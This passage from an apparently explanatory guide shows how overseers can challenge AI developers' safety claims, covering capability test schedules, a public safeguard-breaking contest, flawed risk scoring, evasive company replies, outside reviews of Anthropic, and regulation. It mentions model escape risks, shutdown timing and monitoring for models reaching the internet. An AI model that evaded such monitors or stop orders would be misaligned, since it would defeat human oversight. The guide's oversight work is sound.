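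The record since then is not encouraging. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend. A newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations. Once a model passes every task, the tests can no longer measure how much better its successor is.

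The revision has a practical consequence. A company that expected abilities to double every eight months might test every six months, during which they would grow by a factor of

2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the company would have to test about every three and a half months to keep growth between tests the same. An overseer can ask what rate of progress the company assumed when it set its testing schedule, and when anyone last checked that assumption.

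### Letting experts search freely

Every method so far requires someone to name an ability before testing for it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks defined in advance. The alternative is to give experts plenty of time with the model and let them follow whatever looks interesting. A virologist who notices an unexpectedly good answer can pursue it for a week, which no fixed set of questions allows.

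The drawback is that the result depends heavily on who takes part. Gray Swan ran a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to break models' safeguards. Only 1,179 of them, or 26%, succeeded even once, although every ranked model gave way to somebody. If an overseer had picked three participants at random, the chance that all three would have found nothing is

0.74^3 ≈ 0.41

Hired experts should do much better than random entrants, some of whom probably gave up after a few minutes. The contest also gave entrants a goal, so it measured their skill at getting past safeguards, not their ability to notice something nobody had thought of. But it is a reason to distrust a report that "three experts found no problems", especially if the company chose the experts.

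Free exploration also leaves a poor record of what nobody tried. The empty parts of a fault tree show what hasn't been examined, but if an expert doesn't mention a subject, they may have examined it thoroughly or never thought of it. However, a fault tree can direct everyone's attention to the same branches, as a developer's list can.

The two approaches work well together if the free search comes first. A security specialist with five days might spend the first two exploring the assistant without seeing the overseer's tree, logging what they try. The overseer would then show them the tree, add any routes they had found, and ask them to spend the last three days on untested steps where attackers without AI usually fail. The specialist should have the tools customers will have and a version of the assistant that does not refuse.

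## Putting challenges to the developer and judging the answers

An overseer who has followed the earlier steps will have far more doubts than any company can answer before a release. An STPA of the invented company could produce about 170 loss scenarios, and the guide words, defeaters and untested steps of the fault tree add more. A company that receives 200 questions at once will probably answer the easy ones, so the overseer needs a way to pick the ten that matter most.

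### The trouble with multiplied scores

Teams that use FMEA usually choose among failures by multiplying each one's scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The product, called the *risk priority number*, ranges from 1 to 1,000 when each score runs from 1 to 10. Shebl and colleagues, who compared two hospital teams' FMEAs with incident reports, also judged this calculation mathematically flawed.

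The scales are *ordinal*, which means that they give an order but no distances. A failure with severity 8 is worse than one with severity 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying by 8 instead of 4 has no clear meaning. Take two failures that both score 192:

| Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Score | Score if severity rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
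| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

One extra point of severity adds 64 to the minor failure and only 24 to the grave one. If a team learned that both failures were slightly worse than it had thought, it would therefore give priority to the minor one.

Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and many of these cover very different failures. For example, 24 combinations of ratings give 60. A failure that kills people (10), seldom happens (2) and is fairly easy to notice (3) scores 60. A nuisance (2) that happens constantly (10) and is just as easy to notice (3) also scores 60.

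The probability scores were also doubtful in practice, because they bore little relation to how often staff in the two hospitals had reported the same failures. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. Under-reporting may explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much.

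If a developer ranks its hazards by multiplying three scores for each one, the overseer can ask to see the scores separately and look for hazards with high severity scores that are ranked low.

### Severity first, then weakness of evidence

Sorting uses only the order of a scale, so it avoids the problem. The overseer first groups the hazards by the worst loss each could lead to. Within each group, the hazards with the weakest evidence come first. Four grades of evidence are enough, starting with the weakest:

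1. Nobody has looked.
2. The company says that it has dealt with the hazard but has shown nothing.
3. The company has run a test, but the test could have missed the problem.
4. Somebody independent has repeated the test or watched the safeguard work.

Part of the list for the coding assistant might look like this:

| Hazard | Worst loss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use a version that nobody tested | Deaths | The company says that the versions match |
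| The release committee believes that the assistant is less capable than it is | Deaths | The cyber team made one attempt at each task |
| During the tests, the assistant can reach outside computers | Essential services stop | Nobody has checked the block on network access |
| The assistant holds passwords that its task does not require | Customers lose data | Nobody has looked |

There is no column for probability because estimates of it are so unreliable, as the seven teams' figures for the ammonia store showed. A company may still argue that a hazard is too unlikely to matter, but it must support that claim with evidence, like any other.

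The ordering's weakness is that it always puts a remote chance of deaths ahead of a near-certain theft of customers' data. To offset this, the overseer can keep two of the ten places for less severe hazards that look likely. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because estimates made from public documents would look more precise than they were. They left the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history. An overseer with a deadline still has to choose, and can at least see the quality of the evidence from outside the company.

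### What a challenge contains

A doubt and a description of the evidence that would settle it are enough for a conversation. To get an answer in time, the overseer should write down five things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Customers use a version that nobody tested |
| Claim at stake | "Customers receive the version that the cyber team tested" |
| Evidence that would settle it | Proof that the tested and released files are identical, or test results for the released ones |
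| Deadline | Wednesday at noon, which leaves time for a second question before the committee meets on Monday |
| If there is no answer | The overseer tells the committee that the claim has no support and recommends a delay |

The hardest part of challenging a developer can be finding a claim specific enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. When a claim is this vague, the overseer's first challenge to the developer is a request to state it precisely.

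Other claims are easy to target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers its claims about misalignment, and Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is close to a claim of completeness, so an overseer could challenge it by naming one serious hazard that the company's threat model leaves out.

A claim with a number is better still. OpenAI stated in November that it can stop the model output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anyone can check this with a stopwatch. But the figure excludes the time before the order, which made up almost all of the 64-hour delay in the invented weekend incident. OpenAI also described an automatic stop when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The most useful evidence would therefore be the record of an unannounced drill, timed from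 the moment somebody opened an internet connection.

The stated consequence has to be one the overseer can carry out, because an empty threat makes the next deadline easier to ignore. For example, a board member can vote against the release, and an outside reviewer whose contract allows it can publish that a question went unanswered.

Written questions have had some success. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. The answers came from OpenAI, so they are not independent evidence, but an overseer can later compare written answers with what happened.

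### One hazard through two rounds

Suppose the overseer sends the challenge about untested versions on Monday of the second week of testing. On Wednesday, the company replies: "We take version control extremely seriously. The release record confirms that the cyber team tested version 3.1 and that customers will receive version 3.1."

The first sentence contains no information. The second is evidence only that two things have the same name. The training team has been changing the assistant, and somebody may have saved the new files under the old name.

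In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) describes the same problem with real products. Outsiders cannot confirm that the system in a safety report is the one they are using, and a model may change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. Tang's first remedy is to publish a *hash* of each version, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash.

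The overseer therefore writes back: "Please have someone outside the training team calculate the hashes of the files that the cyber team tested on its first day and of the files that the product team will release, including the filters and settings. If any hashes differ, list every change. We need this by noon on Friday."

On Friday the company reports that the model's hashes differ. The training team gave the assistant a little extra training on Tuesday so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests, and the company considers the change too small to matter.

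The overseer cannot judge how much a little extra training matters, but remembers the guide-word question about whether the assistant had failed its tasks or refused them. If the assistant refused some of them, training it to refuse less could turn a recorded failure into a success. The overseer says the company can settle the challenge by either repeating the tests on the new version or releasing the version it tested. The company decides to release the tested version and shows that the hashes now match. The overseer closes the challenge and notes that the answer holds only until the next change.

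Matching hashes don't show that the tests were any good, and here the company calculated the hashes itself. Tang's other remedies address part of this problem. The developer would run its tests inside secure hardware that keeps a complete transcript, then deposit a copy of the model so that people could check the transcript and the model later.

### Replies that leave the question open

The company's remark about taking version control seriously is a common kind of non-answer. The easiest way to spot one is to check whether the reply contains the evidence described in the challenge.

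| Reply | What is missing | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a rigorous process." | Anything the process has found | What did it find last time, and what did you change? |
| "We have seen no sign of this." | A reason to think that somebody would have noticed | How would you have noticed, and how soon? |
| "It is below our threshold." | The distance to the threshold | What is your estimate, and what range is plausible? |
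| "Our staff do not believe it." | Who answered, and what you asked them | How many did you ask, and how many replied? |
| "The report covers that." | The place | On which page? |
| "We will fix it after release." | Protection until then | Who will fix it, by what date, and what protects customers meanwhile? |
| "That is confidential." | Whether the conclusion depends on it | Which independent person has seen it, and do they agree with you? |

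Anthropic has let outsiders check its reports, which provides some real examples. In its public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may have been true, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

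An earlier Anthropic report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the summary had counted one missing response as negative, and also criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. An overseer who asked how many people had replied could have found the missing response.

A developer's answer that "we have seen no sign of this" can be sincere but worthless as evidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. If an overseer had asked about misuse during those months, an honest "no sign" would have depended partly on those flawed classifiers. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, according to the same analysis, so it is reasonable to ask for a page number.

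### What access changes

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public examples of how a developer's answers change when outsiders can see more. For the first review, METR (2025) obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the company's report and the review went through several revisions. METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The next year, Anthropic revised another report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each version, so readers can compare the company's first answer with its second.

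The staff survey came up in a review of a different section, on the danger that a model could automate research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An overseer should likewise record separately, for each challenge, whether the claim seems true and whether the company has supported it.

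Less access produces a thinner review. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

The November study went much further. METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, putting in the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, saw internal figures on models, computing and staff, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges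 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

METR used the same access to check the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version, with its "not yet by a factor of 2", had much less reason to suspect this.

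The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

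An outside reviewer should secure that right in writing before starting work, because even generous access can come with conditions. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and internal tools, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions. Access is also of little use to someone who cannot interpret what they see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in how tests go wrong among an evaluator's needs, along with financial independence. A board member without this expertise can use their own access to bring in a specialist.

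### Who should see the evidence

Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only summaries of a company's operational figures. They suggest that a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party audit the full data. METR's November study was close to this arrangement, except that Anthropic had agreed to it voluntarily.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that outsiders should see the evidence as well as an auditor's verdict. They can then form their own views and notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly, and other companies can copy safety measures that work. She also argues that readers should not have to trust one group's judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions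 in the November study but accepts them as a condition of having the study. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Each position suits a different kind of evidence. A list of open exceptions in a company's sandbox would help an attacker, and an auditor can count the exceptions without much interpretation. A judgement about a model's aims depends on contested methods, so publishing the evidence matters more. The overseer can ask the company to justify each redaction separately instead of accepting one reason for all.

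### Legal powers in late 2026

Regulators can ask more of a developer than a reviewer under contract can. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Act's Code of Practice commit to a structured search for serious risks, including risks beyond the four the Code names. A European official can therefore challenge how a signatory searched, as well as what it found.

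California's SB 53 gives companies more latitude. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

The same report lists several questions that California has not settled, including how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state also needs stronger outside evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. These gaps make it harder to challenge a developer, because a vague framework gives an overseer no precise claim to question, and without incident reports the overseer has nothing to compare the developer's answer with.

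Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a published framework may describe who can stop a model, but not whether warnings are taking longer to reach that person each month. Current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose such figures. An overseer with the power to demand information can request them as part of a challenge. Otherwise, the overseer can ask the company to volunteer them and record any refusal.

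The scope of a company's commitments matters too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match the Californian law and the European Code. Its processes apply to released models. They apply to models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. If the overseer's hazard is that an internal agent has too many passwords, the company could reply that the framework does not cover it. The overseer should then ask which other document does.

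### Asking before the model is finished

Most of the challenges so far arrive just before a release, when delay is expensive and people want to approve it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, suggests an earlier opportunity. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases will be difficult.

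The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. None of the headings mentions how OpenAI looked for hazards. The company may cover this within one of the parts, and an overseer can ask where.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. An overseer can attach a challenge to each stage. Before research begins, the invented company might have to show that its test computers cannot reach the internet. Before its staff use the assistant, it might have to show who reads the alerts at weekends. These early challenges leave fewer questions for the last two weeks and come while the company can still change its design easily.

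### Review time and release schedules

Developers now release models faster than anyone can review them thoroughly. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It published its summary on 1 September. Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a summary on Claude Opus 5.5, again after ten business days of access. METR stated that the second review was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries, although METR approved the final text.

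Both summaries appeared during the eleven weeks of the larger study. If a company released a model every three weeks and each one needed a review that long, the overseer would need

11 / 3 ≈ 4

teams working at once. Results also come late. METR published its judgement on the models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks afterwards. The April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case took three months.

An overseer can save time by noting how quickly each answer goes out of date. Some answers change slowly, such as who may halt a test, how the company searches for hazards, and whether alerts reach the right person. The overseer can examine these thoroughly once a year, and again after a reorganisation or an incident. The model's version, tools and permissions, and the effort put into elicitation, can change with every release, so the overseer has to ask about them each time.

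Suppose that six of the overseer's ten challenges concern the organisation and four concern the assistant. At one release every three weeks, or about 17 a year, asking everything each time would mean 170 answers to judge. Asking the six once and the four every time would mean

6 + 4 × 17 = 74

which is less than half as many. The saving disappears if the company reorganises often, and the overseer should ask at each release whether it has.

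Some of the four will still take longer than the schedule allows, especially if a specialist has to repeat a test. The overseer can then recommend a smaller release instead of a refusal, limiting the assistant to a few hundred customers and giving it no access to their passwords until the answers arrive.
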